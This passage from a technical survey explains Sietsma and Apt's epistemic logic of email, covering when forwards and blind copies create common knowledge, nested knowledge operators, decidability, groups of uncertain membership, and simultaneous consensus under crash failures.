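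In C_H C_B C_A m, the operator C_A is redundant because C_A m is equivalent to m, but C_B is not redundant. Suppose Clare forwards m to Bob and Daniel, and Alma forwards nothing. Bob, Clare and Daniel then have common knowledge of m, so C_H m is true. But Alma doesn't know that Bob has heard of m, so C_B m is false, and so is C_H C_B m. To distinguish this history from the one in which Alma forwards m, Clare and Daniel need to see the layer that Alma added.

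### Groups that act in turn

The same order of operators appears when groups have to act one after another. Ben-Zvi and Moses (2013), in *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks*, illustrate this with a revolt in Roman Judea. An instigator may start it at any time. The hard-liners must join together, once the instigator has acted. The discontented masses must also join together, and not before the hard-liners. The supporters of the old regime come last. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that when the masses rise, they have common knowledge that the hard-liners have common knowledge of the instigator's action. When the supporters of the old regime join, they have common knowledge of this whole nested statement.

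The proof starts from the result used in the handshake example, that people who can only act together have common knowledge that they are acting. The hard-liners act only if e has happened, so when they act they have common knowledge of e. They remember having acted, so they keep this common knowledge. The masses act only after the hard-liners, and when the masses act, they have common knowledge that they are acting. So they have common knowledge of everything that must be true for them to act, including that the hard-liners have common knowledge of e.

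Ben-Zvi and Moses also ask what communication this requires. Chandy and Misra had answered the question for single agents without clocks. Agent 3 can know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows of an event only after a chain of messages has run from the place of the event through agent 1 and then agent 2 to agent 3. In the email story, K_c K_b m fits this pattern, because it becomes true when Bob's forward completes a chain from Clare through Alma and Bob back to Clare. K_c K_a m does not fit, since Clare knows that Alma knows m without having heard from her. Clare can know this only because she assumes delivery.

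Ben-Zvi and Moses prove a corresponding necessary condition for nested common knowledge in systems with clocks and known limits on delivery times. For every group in the formula, there must have been a moment at which some agent's information was sure to reach all members of that group by now. These moments must form a chain, starting with the innermost operator's group, in which information flows from each moment to the next. Information can flow through messages, or through silence when everyone knows that a message would otherwise have come.

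To prove this, suppose a group has n members and d time steps have passed since the event, counting the first and the last. Common knowledge within the group implies K_w, where w is the word that lists the members in turn, d times over. By an earlier theorem of theirs, each of these d × n letters needs a moment from which information was sure to reach the agent it names, and these moments may repeat but cannot go back in time. There are at most d different moments, so one of them must serve at least n letters in a row. Those n letters include every member, so information was sure to reach the whole group from that moment.

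Ben-Zvi and Moses's model, with its clocks and delays, differs from Sietsma and Apt's, so the theorem does not carry over directly. But the chain of emails has this shape. Clare's message m reaches everyone in A, Alma's later forward reaches everyone in B, and Bob's still later forward reaches everyone in H.

### Replies, and when nesting collapses

Email programs treat replying and forwarding as different actions, but Sietsma and Apt need only forwards. If Daniel replies to Clare with a note k, his message is a forward of m to Clare, f(d, k.m, {c}). If he replies to all, it is f(d, k.m, {a, c, d}), which goes to the sender and every recipient of the original. A reply may look different on screen, but the people involved learn the same things.

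The content of Daniel's reply to all is C_A (r ∧ C_A m), where r is the reply. The inner and outer groups are the same, and C_A C_A m is equivalent to C_A m because a group that has common knowledge of something has common knowledge that it does. The reply gives the three of them common knowledge of r, including the note k, but adds nothing to what they know about m, which was already common knowledge among them. If emails could get lost, a reply would also confirm that m had arrived.

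Parikh gives the general rule that if every member of V is also a member of U, then C_U C_V φ, C_V C_U φ and C_U φ are all equivalent. In that case, a path for U and a path for V, joined in either order, form a path for U. Both nested formulas therefore require φ to be true in every state that U can reach, just as C_U φ does.

If Daniel replies to Clare alone, the new group {c, d} lies inside A, so C_{c,d} C_A m is equivalent to C_A m. Clare and Daniel have common knowledge of his reply, but Alma doesn't know that he has written. In state 2 neither group contains the other, since Bob isn't in A and Clare and Daniel aren't in B. The groups share Alma because whoever forwards a message takes part in both the original and the forward. One shared member is not enough to reduce C_B C_A m to a single common knowledge operator, and the nested formula remains weaker than common knowledge of m among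 all four people.

Alma could have made m common knowledge among all four people from the start by forwarding it to Bob, Clare and Daniel in one email. The content of that forward includes C_{a,b,c,d} C_A m, which simplifies to C_{a,b,c,d} m because the four participants include everyone in A.

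## When a whole group has common knowledge of a message

After Bob's forward to Clare and Daniel, Alma still didn't know whether Clare knew that Bob knew of her message. Another email could settle that question but might raise a new one, and Sietsma and Apt ask whether this process can ever end in common knowledge. They quote a blog post whose writers called for the boycott of a journal and hoped to make the editors' misconduct common knowledge in their community. Their main theorem shows that if supporters just keep forwarding the accusation to new people, the community never gets common knowledge of the message, because that requires somebody to send one email to everyone.

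### One email for everyone

Say that a group shares an email if every member is a participant in it, as its sender or as a listed recipient. For emails without blind copies, the theorem says that in any legal state:

G has common knowledge of m exactly when G shares an email that is m or contains m.

One direction of the theorem is already familiar, since the participants in an email have common knowledge of that email and of every message it contains. The other direction is surprising because it means that several emails to smaller groups can never give the whole group common knowledge of a message, as a single email to everyone does. A second part of the theorem concerns common knowledge of who received blind copies.

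A group has common knowledge of m exactly when all its members are participants in m, or all are participants in a single email that contains m. In state 3, after Bob's forward, the participant sets are {Alma, Clare, Daniel}, {Alma, Bob} and {Bob, Clare, Daniel}. Every pair of people is in at least one of these sets, so any two of the four have common knowledge of m, but the four together do not.

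Even common knowledge of m in every group of three does not guarantee common knowledge in the whole group. Suppose Alma forwards m to Bob and Clare, then separately to Bob and Daniel, and Bob forwards the first of these emails to Clare and Daniel. Any three of the four people share an email that is m or contains it. But no email includes all four, and K_a K_d K_c K_b m is false.

Forwarding only to new people does much worse. If Clare takes no part in any of the forwards, she can't rule out that nobody forwarded her email, in which case only she, Alma and Daniel know of it. So E_G^2 m is false for any group G that contains Clare and somebody she didn't write to, even if thousands of people have read her message.

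A single email can create common knowledge in a group of any size. In the workshop version of their paper, Sietsma and Apt mention a 2010 newspaper report about Wouter Bos, a former deputy prime minister of the Netherlands. Bos emailed a new address to hundreds of influential contacts and mistakenly listed them all openly instead of using blind copies. In the model, this email gave all the recipients common knowledge of the message, including its list of recipients.

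### Deleting emails one at a time

To prove the harder direction, suppose G shares no email that is m or contains m. We need a path from the actual state to a state without m, where each step follows the relation of some member of G. Sietsma and Apt construct it by deleting emails.

If nobody has forwarded an email and some member j of G neither sent nor received it, then j can't tell the actual state from the one without that email, because j has sent and received the same messages in both. Deleting the email is therefore a single step along j's relation. The deletion may leave another email with no forwards, which can then be deleted too if some member of G neither sent nor received it. We can repeat this until no such email is left, which must happen eventually because a state contains finitely many emails.

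The emails that remain are exactly those that G shares, together with their parts. The process never deletes a shared email, and it can't delete a part of one, because somebody has forwarded that part. It deletes any other email after deleting all its forwards. The resulting state is G's core. If m is not in the core, the path leads to a state without m, so G lacks common knowledge of m. If m is in the core, G shares an email that is m or contains it.

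Each state along the path has to be legal. A forward can't exist without its original, so the process deletes only emails that nobody has forwarded. Deleting an email must also not leave anyone with a note they had no way of getting. Suppose Clare sends Bob a note and he types it into a new message to Daniel. Nobody has forwarded Clare's email, but without it Bob would have no way of getting the note. Sietsma and Apt therefore add the notes in a deleted email to those that its recipients held from the start. Agent j isn't one of these recipients and doesn't know what notes other people started with, so j doesn't notice this change either.

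The proof therefore depends on people not knowing one another's initial notes. Suppose instead that all four had common knowledge that only Clare started with a certain note. If Bob then typed this note into a new email to the other three, all four would have common knowledge that Clare had sent the note to somebody, even if they shared no email of hers. But they wouldn't have common knowledge of any particular message from her, because the note could have reached Bob in many ways.

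The construction also limits how many levels of "everyone knows" can hold. Deleting m and the emails that contain it is enough to reach a state without m. If there are n such emails, including m, and G shares none of them, then E_G^n m is false.

### Four emails among four people

The example with which Sietsma and Apt open their paper continues the story of Alma, Bob, Clare and Daniel:

1. Clare emails Alma and Daniel (m).
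2. Alma forwards Clare's email to Bob (m′).
3. Bob forwards Alma's email to Clare and Daniel, with a blind copy to Alma (m″).
4. Alma forwards Bob's email to Clare and Daniel, with a blind copy to Bob (m‴).

All four people now have a copy of the last email, which contains the other three, but they don't have common knowledge of Clare's message. The theorem also holds for emails with blind copies, and for groups of three or more only the sender and the listed recipients count. Bob isn't listed on m or m‴, Alma isn't listed on m″, and Clare and Daniel aren't listed on m′, so no email has all four as its sender or listed recipients.

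Deleting an email takes two steps when the missing person has a blind copy. Bob has a blind copy of m‴, so he can rule out states in which Alma never sent it. But Clare can't see that he got a copy, so she considers it possible that he didn't. In a state where he didn't, Bob can't tell whether Alma sent the email. Deleting m‴ therefore takes a step of Clare's followed by a step of Bob's. Clare and Alma can delete m″ in the same way, and then Clare can delete m′ and Bob can delete m.

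Sietsma and Apt don't count levels, but the shortest paths give the following numbers, where G is the group of all four people.

| Latest email | First level that fails | A false formula at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m | E_G m | K_b m |
| m′ | E_G^2 m | K_c K_b m |
| m″, with a blind copy to Alma | E_G^4 m | K_c K_a K_c K_b m |
| m‴, with a blind copy to Bob | E_G^6 m | K_c K_b K_c K_a K_c K_b m |

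After the fourth email, five levels of "everyone knows" are true and the sixth is false. If Alma and Bob kept forwarding each other's latest email to Clare and Daniel, each new email would add two levels.

Alma could have ended the process with the fourth email by listing Bob openly:

f(a, m″, {b, c, d}).

All four would then share an email that contains m, m′ and m″, so they would have common knowledge of all three. Forwarding m alone to all four would also make m common knowledge, but not m′ and m″.

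The preprint of the paper contains a slip in this example. It lists the note in Clare's message as Alma's at the start, lists no notes for the other three, and calls the state legal. But Clare could then send the note only if she had received it in an earlier email, and the only emails she receives are forwards of her own. So the note has to be Clare's at the start. The slip, which Sietsma's 2012 thesis repeats, doesn't affect the result.

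### A misdirected reply

*The Logic of Email Communication* (Sietsma, 2011), a set of talk slides, describes a similar exchange from Sietsma's own experience. Loes, a fellow student, emailed Sietsma and copied in her own supervisor, Rohit. Sietsma forwarded the email to another supervisor, Krzysztof, who replied only to Loes, with a blind copy to Sietsma. Because Rohit had not received the reply, Sietsma forwarded it to him and Loes, with a blind copy to Krzysztof.

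Everyone now had Krzysztof's reply, but the forward had not fully repaired the mistake. Loes couldn't see that Krzysztof had been blind-copied on the forward, and without that copy he wouldn't know that Rohit had seen his reply. So Loes didn't know that Krzysztof knew that Rohit knew of the reply.

The group also lacks common knowledge of the email from Loes that started the exchange. As far as Loes knows, Krzysztof may think that Rohit has seen only this first email. In that case Rohit wouldn't know that Krzysztof had heard of it. So Loes doesn't know that Krzysztof knows that Rohit knows that Krzysztof knows of her email, and the fourth level of "everyone knows" fails. In the exchange between Alma and her friends, the first failure comes at the sixth level, because Bob wrote to both Clare and Daniel, whereas Krzysztof left Rohit out.

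Sietsma's solution is to forward the reply to Loes, Rohit and Krzysztof with all three listed. The theorem requires an email that contains the reply and has all four as participants, but it doesn't matter who sends it. Krzysztof or Loes could also have sent one, so the slides' claim that Sietsma's solution is the only way to correct the mistake is a little too strong.

### Clocks and schedules

The theorem relies on people having no clocks and no agreed schedule. The chapter on phone calls in Sietsma's thesis shows what a difference these can make.

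Suppose four people each know a secret, and whenever two of them talk on the phone they tell each other every secret they know. Four calls are enough for everyone to learn everything: Alma calls Bob, Clare calls Daniel, Alma calls Clare, and Bob calls Daniel. (For larger groups of n people the minimum is 2n − 4 calls.) Suppose also that they publicly agree on this schedule beforehand, and that everyone notices when a call takes place, even without knowing who is talking. After four calls, everyone knows that the schedule is complete. Sietsma proves that they then have common knowledge that everyone knows all the secrets, although no call involved more than two people. This is possible because the whole group agreed on the schedule and noticed every call.

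Without such signals, phone calls can give a group less common knowledge than emails can. Apt later worked on a logic of gossip, in which people exchange secrets by phone and don't notice other people's calls. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (2019) reports that a group of three or more then has common knowledge only of formulas that are true after every possible sequence of calls. This is because each call has only two participants, so three people never learn anything together.

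If two people a and b haven't called each other and φ contains no negation, they have common knowledge of φ exactly when K_a K_b K_a K_b φ is true, so four levels of knowledge are enough. With emails, no fixed number of levels is enough, because forwards can contain other forwards. Suppose Clare emails Alma, forwards that email to Bob, forwards the forward to Alma, and so on. Each email adds a level to what Alma and Bob know about each other's knowledge of the first email, but they never have common knowledge of it, because Clare never sends one email to both of them.

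### A test for nested formulas

The main theorem covers formulas with a single common-knowledge operator. The following test for nested formulas is derived from the deletion argument, but Sietsma and Apt do not state it. The test applies to emails without blind copies.

The formula C_{G_1} C_{G_2} … C_{G_k} m is true in a legal state exactly when there are messages m_1, …, m_k such that:

- m_1 is in the state;
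- each later message is equal to the one before it or is a part of it;
- every member of G_i is a participant in m_i, for each i;
- m is equal to m_k or is a part of it.

For k = 1 this is the theorem itself. For larger k, first suppose that such messages exist. From a state that contains m_i, the members of G_i can reach only states that contain m_i, and these also contain the next message in the list. We can therefore add the operators one at a time, starting with the innermost, as in the proof that a message is equivalent to its epistemic content.

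For the converse, suppose the nested formula is true and the test is correct for k − 1 operators. The core of G_1 is reachable for G_1, so C_{G_2} … C_{G_k} m is true there. By the test for k − 1 operators, the core contains a message m_2 that begins a suitable list for the groups G_2 to G_k. Like every email in the core, m_2 is either an email that G_1 shares or part of one, and that shared email can serve as m_1.

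One can check the formula by deleting emails until only the core of G_1 is left, then deleting more until only the core of G_2 within it is left, and so on. The formula is true if m remains at the end.

State 3 contains m, m′ and m″ without blind copies. C_{c,d} C_{a,b} m is true there because Clare and Daniel are participants in m″, which contains m′, and Alma and Bob are participants in m′. With the operators reversed, C_{a,b} C_{c,d} m is also true, because Alma and Bob share m′, which contains m, and Clare and Daniel are participants in m. But C_{a,c} C_{a,b} m is false, because the only email that Alma and Clare share is m, and Bob isn't a participant in it.

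When each group has just one member, the test covers formulas such as K_a K_c K_b m. By this test, knowledge from separate forwards doesn't combine. Suppose Alma and Clare each forward m to Bob in separate emails. Then K_a K_b m and K_c K_b m are both true. But K_a K_c K_b m would require an email involving Alma that contains an email involving Clare that contains or is an email involving Bob. No such email exists, because Alma's forward contains only m, which was not originally sent to Bob. Alma doesn't know that Clare has written to Bob.

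The test also determines the whole level of m, the set of words w for which K_w m is true. Each email that contains m and that nobody has forwarded contributes every word that consists of a word over the participants of its outermost layer, then a word over those of the next layer, and so on, ending with a word over the participants of m. The level of m is the union of these contributions. If nobody has forwarded m, m itself contributes the words over its own participants. In state 3 the only such email is m″, which is why C_H C_B C_A m described the whole level there.

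### Formulas with "or" and "not"

The core can also be used to test common knowledge of positive formulas, which are built from messages using only "and", "or" and common-knowledge operators. For any such formula φ, C_G φ is true exactly when φ is true in G's core. If C_G φ is true, φ must be true in the core because the core is reachable. Conversely, if φ is true in the core, it is true in every state that G can reach, because each of those states contains all the core's emails and adding emails never makes a positive formula false. This result also follows from the deletion argument.

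One consequence is that if a group has common knowledge that somebody has sent m_1 or m_2, then for at least one of the two messages, it has common knowledge that somebody has sent it. This doesn't hold for common knowledge in general. When Alice and two other players each hold one of the cards p, q and r, they have common knowledge that Alice holds one of the three, but not of which one.

The method fails for formulas with "not", because an additional email can make them false. In the three-state model, Bob knows in state 2 that Clare doesn't know that he knows m. In the full model of all legal states, he doesn't know this, because Alma may also have forwarded m′ to Clare. Checking a formula with negation can therefore require looking at states with more emails than the actual one, and there are infinitely many.

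### Axioms and decidability

Because the full model is infinite, a computer may not always be able to determine whether a given formula is true in a given state. The truth of formulas is decidable if some procedure always gives the right answer. A separate question is whether there is a complete axiomatisation, a system of axioms and rules that can prove every formula true in all legal states. Sietsma's 2011 slides list decidability and a complete axiomatisation among the project's long-term aims, along with software to check formulas.

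The workshop version of Sietsma and Apt reports a decision procedure for positive formulas and a complete axiomatisation for formulas without knowledge operators. One such formula is m′ → m, which means that if Alma's forward was sent, so was Clare's original. A later version adds a decision procedure for formulas that may contain negation but have no knowledge operator inside another. Neither procedure covers formulas that combine negation with nested knowledge operators, such as K_b ¬K_c K_b m. The axiomatisation still didn't cover formulas with knowledge operators.

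Sietsma had not found a general decision procedure by the time of the December 2012 thesis. The thesis gives one for a different logic of email, which has no operator for common knowledge. This logic has two operators for what an individual knows. One is based on the assumption that people have read every email they received, and the other counts only the emails they sent, including replies and forwards. The logic also drops the requirement that states be legal, so it can be used to analyse an incomplete collection of emails.

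The procedure removes the knowledge operators one at a time. On the first reading of "knows", Bob knows m exactly when he has sent or received an email that is m or contains it, so the procedure can replace "Bob knows m" with a list of all such emails joined by "or". The list is infinite, but each state has a deepest email, and no email with more layers can be in that state. Sietsma proves that for each formula and state, it is enough to check emails up to some finite number of layers. The proof covers emails without blind copies, and Sietsma conjectures that a version of the procedure also works with blind copies.

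Sietsma believes that this second logic has no complete axiomatisation, but the thesis doesn't prove it. The axioms would have to express that Bob doesn't know of m if he has received no email that contains it, and infinitely many emails could contain m.

The same difficulty arises in the logic with common knowledge and makes it non-compact even for one person's knowledge. By the main theorem, no state satisfies both K_b m and the negation of every email that involves Bob and either is m or contains it. But any finite part of this set is true in some state, because Bob could have heard of m through an email with more layers than any that the finite part rules out. As with ordinary common knowledge, non-compactness leaves open whether finite proofs could establish each formula that is true in all legal states.

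Later work has studied related logics. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* reports decision procedures for formulas of the logic of gossip without nested common-knowledge operators. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (2025) gives axioms for a logic in which messages may arrive some time after they are sent. Its operators describe what individual agents know, and its axiom that whatever an agent knows is true applies only before any messages are sent. Neither logic has forwards that contain earlier messages. Nobody seems to have published a complete axiomatisation or a general decision procedure for Sietsma and Apt's own logic.

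## Blind copies and groups of uncertain membership

In the cases so far, anyone who could see an email could also see who else had received it. With blind copies, recipients can no longer be sure who else received the message. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, explains that the sender's mail program deletes the Bcc field before sending the message, so the listed recipients have no sign that anybody else got a copy.

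Sietsma and Apt therefore distinguish a message from an email. The email m_X consists of the message m and the set X of its blind-copy recipients, which may be empty. People in X receive m just as the listed recipients do. A forward of the email contains only m, so it reveals nothing about X, even if the sender forwards her own email. For simplicity, they assume that nobody sends the same message twice with different blind copies, and that X never includes the sender or a listed recipient.

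### What each person can rule out

Now let m be a message from Clare to Daniel, with a blind copy to Alma. Bob does not receive it. The actual email is m_{a}, and the table shows which emails each person cannot rule out.

| Person | Role | Cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clare | sender | m_{a} |
| Daniel | listed recipient | m_∅, m_{a}, m_{b}, m_{a,b} |
| Alma | blind-copy recipient | m_{a}, m_{a,b} |
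| Bob | none | m_∅, m_{a}, no email at all |

Alma knows that Daniel knows m, but Daniel does not know that Alma does. Clare, Daniel and Alma all have the same text in their mailboxes, yet they lack common knowledge of m. As in the exchange of four emails, two steps are enough to remove an email that someone has only as a blind copy:

m_{a} ∼_d m_∅ ∼_a no email.

Clare and Alma, however, have common knowledge of m, and also that Alma has a copy. Let i ◄ m mean that i sent m or received it directly, openly or as a blind copy. Neither Clare nor Alma confuses a state where Alma has a blind copy of m with one where she has none. So a ◄ m stays true along every path for the two of them, however long. Sietsma and Apt define the epistemic content of an email from sender c as the conjunction of three parts:

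- EI(m), the epistemic content of the message itself;
- C_{c,i}(EI(m) ∧ i ◄ m) for each i in X;
- K_c m_X, which means that the sender knows exactly who got blind copies.

The sender thus has common knowledge with each blind-copy recipient separately. If Clare also blind-copies Bob, she and Alma have common knowledge of Alma's copy, and she and Bob have common knowledge of Bob's. But the three of them lack common knowledge even of m, because Alma doesn't know whether Bob has it.

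### How a blind copy comes to light

Now suppose that Daniel and Alma each forward m to Bob. Bob learns nothing about Alma from Daniel's forward. He can tell from Alma's forward that she had a blind copy, since people can forward only messages they have sent or received, and the header of m lists only Daniel. If Daniel had forwarded m to Alma, her forward would contain his.

| Pair | Common knowledge that Alma had a copy? | Reason |
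| --- | --- | --- |
| Clare, Alma | yes | Clare sent her the blind copy |
| Alma, Bob | yes | both are participants in Alma's forward |
| Daniel, Bob | no | Daniel doesn't know that Alma had a copy |
| Clare, Bob | no | Clare doesn't know that Alma wrote to Bob |

If Alma replies to all instead, her reply goes to Clare and Daniel and contains m. The three of them then have common knowledge that she had a copy. Any other blind-copy recipients of m don't get the reply, so they learn nothing about Alma.

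Anyone who receives Alma's reply can forward it, and each new recipient can see that she had a copy of m. Alma may never find out how many people know. Sietsma and Apt suggest that email programs disable reply-all for blind-copy recipients, which would prevent accidental disclosures but not deliberate forwards.

### Common knowledge of the exact recipients

The formula m_X means that somebody has sent m with exactly the blind-copy recipients in X. The first part of Sietsma and Apt's main theorem is about common knowledge of m, whoever else received it. The second part is about common knowledge of m_X. For a group G of three or more people, it says that G has common knowledge of m_X exactly when:

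1. every agent in the model is the sender of m, a listed recipient or a member of X;
2. for each i in X, G shares an email that is, or contains, a forward of m by i;
3. G shares an email that is m or contains it.

If somebody has sent m_X, the third condition follows from the other two. When X is not empty, the forwards in condition 2 contain m. When X is empty, condition 1 makes everyone a participant in m, so G shares m itself.

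To see why condition 1 is necessary, suppose that some agent x did not receive m. Since G has at least three members, one of them is neither x nor the sender. That member can't tell whether x got a blind copy, because the sender would have told only x. So G can reach a state in which the set of blind-copy recipients is larger than X.

Condition 2 rules out states with a smaller set. Suppose i is in X but G shares no email containing a forward of m by i. By deleting emails one at a time, as in the proof of the first part, G can reach a state where i has not forwarded m. Some member of G other than i and the sender can't tell that state from one where i never had a copy. When all the conditions hold, nobody is left to add to X, and nobody can be removed because every state G can reach contains the shared forwards.

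In the exchange of four emails, Bob's email m″ meets condition 1 because it involves all four people, including Alma, who received a blind copy. Alma forwarded m″ to Clare and Daniel, so the three of them have common knowledge of exactly who received it. The whole group lacks this common knowledge because Bob received only a blind copy of the forward.

The theorem does not cover pairs, for which Sietsma and Apt say the analysis is tedious. Condition 1 can fail for a pair that has common knowledge of the exact recipients. Suppose Clare, Daniel and Alma are the only agents. Clare sends m to Daniel with no blind copies and then forwards it to Alma. Clare and Alma now have common knowledge of m, and also that Alma got no blind copy, since both can tell. So they have common knowledge that Clare sent the original only to Daniel, although Alma never received it.

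For larger groups, condition 1 is the hardest to meet. Three colleagues who email one another openly don't have common knowledge that nobody else got a copy if anyone else has an email address. The sender can't settle this by writing "I have blind-copied nobody", because notes have no meaning in the model. If emails could contain such statements, and the group had common knowledge that the sender wrote only what she knew, that sentence would be enough to establish this.

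### Why a forward cannot replace a blind copy

A blind copy looks like a shortcut. Instead of blind-copying Alma, Clare could send m to Daniel and then forward it to Alma alone. Either way, Alma gets the text and Daniel knows nothing about it. (Bernstein recommends a forward to people who want their extra recipients to see one another. They should send one forwarded copy to all of them, which makes them participants in the same message.)

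Sietsma and Apt show that a forward and a blind copy differ in what Alma can be sure of. After a blind copy,

K_a ¬K_d K_a m

is true, meaning that Alma knows that Daniel doesn't know that she knows m. The only emails that could show Daniel that she has m are forwards of m by her or to her, and she would have sent or received any of those. Clare has no way of forwarding the list of blind-copy recipients.

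If Clare forwards m to Alma instead, the formula is false. Clare could then send the forwarded message on to Daniel without Alma noticing. Daniel would see that Alma had received m, so Alma can't rule out that he knows.

The general theorem applies when j is a blind-copy recipient of m, nobody has forwarded m to j, and j hasn't forwarded it. For any k other than j and the sender, j then knows m and knows that k doesn't know that j knows it. No legal state with the same initial notes and no blind copies makes both true. In such a state, j can know m only as a listed recipient of some message that contains it, and the sender of that message could have forwarded it to k without j finding out.

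The theorem fails without its condition on forwards. If Daniel has forwarded m to Alma, he knows that she has it, so separate messages reproduce the blind copy except in how one refers to Alma's copy. The same is true if Alma has forwarded m to Daniel.

The difference between a blind copy and a separate forward also depends on what emails can contain. If Clare could write "Alma has a copy of m" to Daniel, then even after a blind copy Alma could not be sure that Daniel doesn't know she knows m, and K_a ¬K_d K_a m would be false in both cases. Sietsma and Apt leave this richer setting for later work. Real emails can contain such sentences, so a separate forward is a better substitute for a blind copy in practice than in the model.

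### Groups given by a description

Clare, Daniel and Alma, considered as a list of named people, lack common knowledge of Clare's email. One could also ask whether the group described as "whoever has a copy of this email" has common knowledge of it. Daniel knows that he belongs to that group but doesn't know that Alma does. *Facebook and the Epistemic Logic of Friendship* (2013) notes more generally that one can pick out a group by a list, by a description such as "Charlie's friends", or by a description that depends on the speaker, such as "friends of mine".

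The simplest way to treat a description of a group is to assume that it fits the same people in every state. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (Humml and Schröder, 2022) does this for sentences such as "it is common knowledge among economists". Common knowledge among economists is then common knowledge among a fixed set of agents, whom the formula doesn't have to list. Satisfiability stays EXPTIME-complete, as it is for listed groups, even though a short description can cover exponentially many agents.

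This doesn't help with blind copies, because who has a copy differs from state to state. In *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups*, Bílková and Sedlár (2023) describe logics for groups whose membership varies in this way as dropping the assumption that membership is common knowledge. Common knowledge among the agents who fit a description D is still truth in every reachable state, but a step from s to t counts only if some agent fits D in both states and cannot tell them apart.

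Let D be "whoever has sent or directly received m". The path that defeated Clare, Daniel and Alma was

m_{a} ∼_d m_∅ ∼_a no email.

Daniel's step counts because he has a copy in both states, while Alma's does not because she has no copy in either. As with the participants in an open email, every step that counts leads to another state with m. D therefore has common knowledge of m once somebody has sent it, no matter who received blind copies and even if nobody knows who all the members of D are.

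*Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent needs to belong to the group only at the start of a step. It also shows that common knowledge can differ between a group given by a list and one given by a description, even when both pick out the same people in the actual state. In its example, two agents are the only Trump supporters. Trump supporters have common knowledge that he was impeached or lost the election, but the two agents as a list do not. A path for the list may include a step by one of them from a state where that agent is not a supporter, and such a step does not count for the description.

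The stricter definition makes no difference if members always know that they are members, as people with a copy of m do. It matters when somebody can belong to a group without knowing it, because she may then consider possible a state in which she does not belong. A step to that state counts only under the stricter definition. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, calls the version that requires membership at both ends of a step "common belief". Under this version, each member i knows that φ is true if she belongs to the group, written K_i(i ∈ D → φ). This kind of common belief still implies truth as long as the group always has at least one member.

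### Deciding in the same round

Computer scientists need groups of uncertain membership when some machines may fail. Suppose n processes exchange messages in rounds, and each starts with the value 0 or 1. They must agree, in the same round, on a value that at least one of them started with. Up to t processes may crash, and a process that crashes during a round may send only some of its messages. Only processes that have not crashed have to agree, so the relevant group is "the processes that have not crashed", and a process may not know which others belong to it.

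When a member of this group decides on v, the group has common knowledge that some process started with v. This follows from the result used in the handshake example, that those who can act only together have common knowledge that they are acting. The result still holds when membership varies, because a step between two points counts only if the process that cannot tell them apart is a member at both.

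Van der Meyden finds that earlier authors defined the group differently, sometimes without noticing. Some counted the processes that have not crashed so far, and others the processes that never will. Some required membership only at the start of a step, and others at both its start and its end. If a crashed process stops running, every active process knows that it is active, so requiring membership at one end or both makes no difference. If a crash disables only the transmitter, a process may keep running without realising that its messages no longer arrive, and the choice can matter. A process decides when K_i(i ∈ D → D has common knowledge that some process started with v) holds. Van der Meyden proves, for both crashes and lost messages, that it doesn't matter in this condition whether D means "not yet failed" or "never fails".

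The natural rule is to decide as soon as this condition holds. Earlier research applied it to processes that send everything they know in every round, which lets them decide as early as possible but requires messages that grow exponentially. With smaller messages, the rule still lets processes decide at least as early as any other rule that exchanges the same information, as long as a process's messages do not depend on whether it has decided.

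Van der Meyden gives a counterexample for when they do. Four processes run a protocol in which up to three may fail to send messages. In the first round, processes 1, 2 and 3 all fail to send a message to process 1, so process 1 doesn't receive even its own message. It learns from this that it is faulty and therefore not in D, the group of nonfaulty processes. K_1(1 ∈ D → φ) is then true for every φ, so under the rule process 1 decides at once. After deciding, it sends only empty messages. Process 4 is the only nonfaulty process, but it has no evidence of a fault, so it cannot decide in the third round. If process 1 had waited and reported the faults, process 4 would have learned that it was the only nonfaulty process and could have decided in that round.

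Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, work out when the rule allows a decision in several practical protocols for crashes. In FloodSet, a textbook protocol, each process repeatedly sends the set of starting values it has heard of. The textbook version decides after t + 1 rounds, because at least one of those rounds has no crash, and after it all the remaining processes have the same set. They prove that the processes have the required common knowledge exactly from time min{t + 1, n − 1}, so if all but one process may crash, the processes can decide one round earlier than in the textbook version. Counting missing messages as well helps only when a process hears from nobody else, and so knows that it is alone. Remembering the counts from earlier rounds does not help further.

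Processes can decide sooner if they tell one another about crashes. Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses showed in 1990 that many early crashes speed up a decision. Common knowledge is delayed longest when crashes occur one per round, so any extra crashes that the survivors could jointly detect early are "wasted". If the waste is W, the processes can decide at time min{t + 1, n − 1} − W. In a new protocol called SendWaste, each process estimates the waste as the number of messages missing in a round minus the round number, and sends the largest estimate it has seen.

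Suppose up to five of ten processes may crash, and three crash in the first round before sending anything. FloodSet decides at time 6. In SendWaste, every survivor misses three messages in round 1, estimates the waste as 3 − 1 = 2, and decides at time 4. Dwork and Moses's protocol sends sets of crashed processes, whereas SendWaste sends a single number along with the known values. Alpturer and colleagues prove that SendWaste never decides more than one round later than Dwork and Moses's protocol, which is as fast as any protocol can be.

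## Passing on a fact without the message that carried it

People often relay a fact, passing it on without the message that carried it. Alma could phone Bob and tell him that the office will be closed tomorrow, without mentioning that Clare had written to her and Daniel about it. If Alma had forwarded the message instead, Bob would have learned from the header that Daniel had received it too. After a relay, he knows the fact and knows that Alma knows it, but he may not know where she heard it or who else has heard it. How much he can work out depends on what he knows about who talks to whom.

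### Players who tell only their own facts

Apt and colleagues model this with *interaction structures*. Each player starts with some facts of her own, and at first only she knows whether they are true. The structure lists the groups within which players can talk. A player can broadcast any fact she knows to be true to any group she belongs to, and everyone in the group receives it at once. A broadcast shows its sender, its group and the fact, but not how the sender learned it.

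Under the simplest rule, which Apt and colleagues call telling, players broadcast only their own facts. With this rule, if Bob knows that Alma knows p, then he and Alma have common knowledge of p. Suppose p is Clare's fact and she never broadcast it to a group that included both Alma and Bob. Then Bob missed every broadcast from which Alma could have learned p. He can't rule out that Clare made none of them, so he can't know that Alma knows p. If he does know it, Clare must have told them both together, which makes p common knowledge between them.

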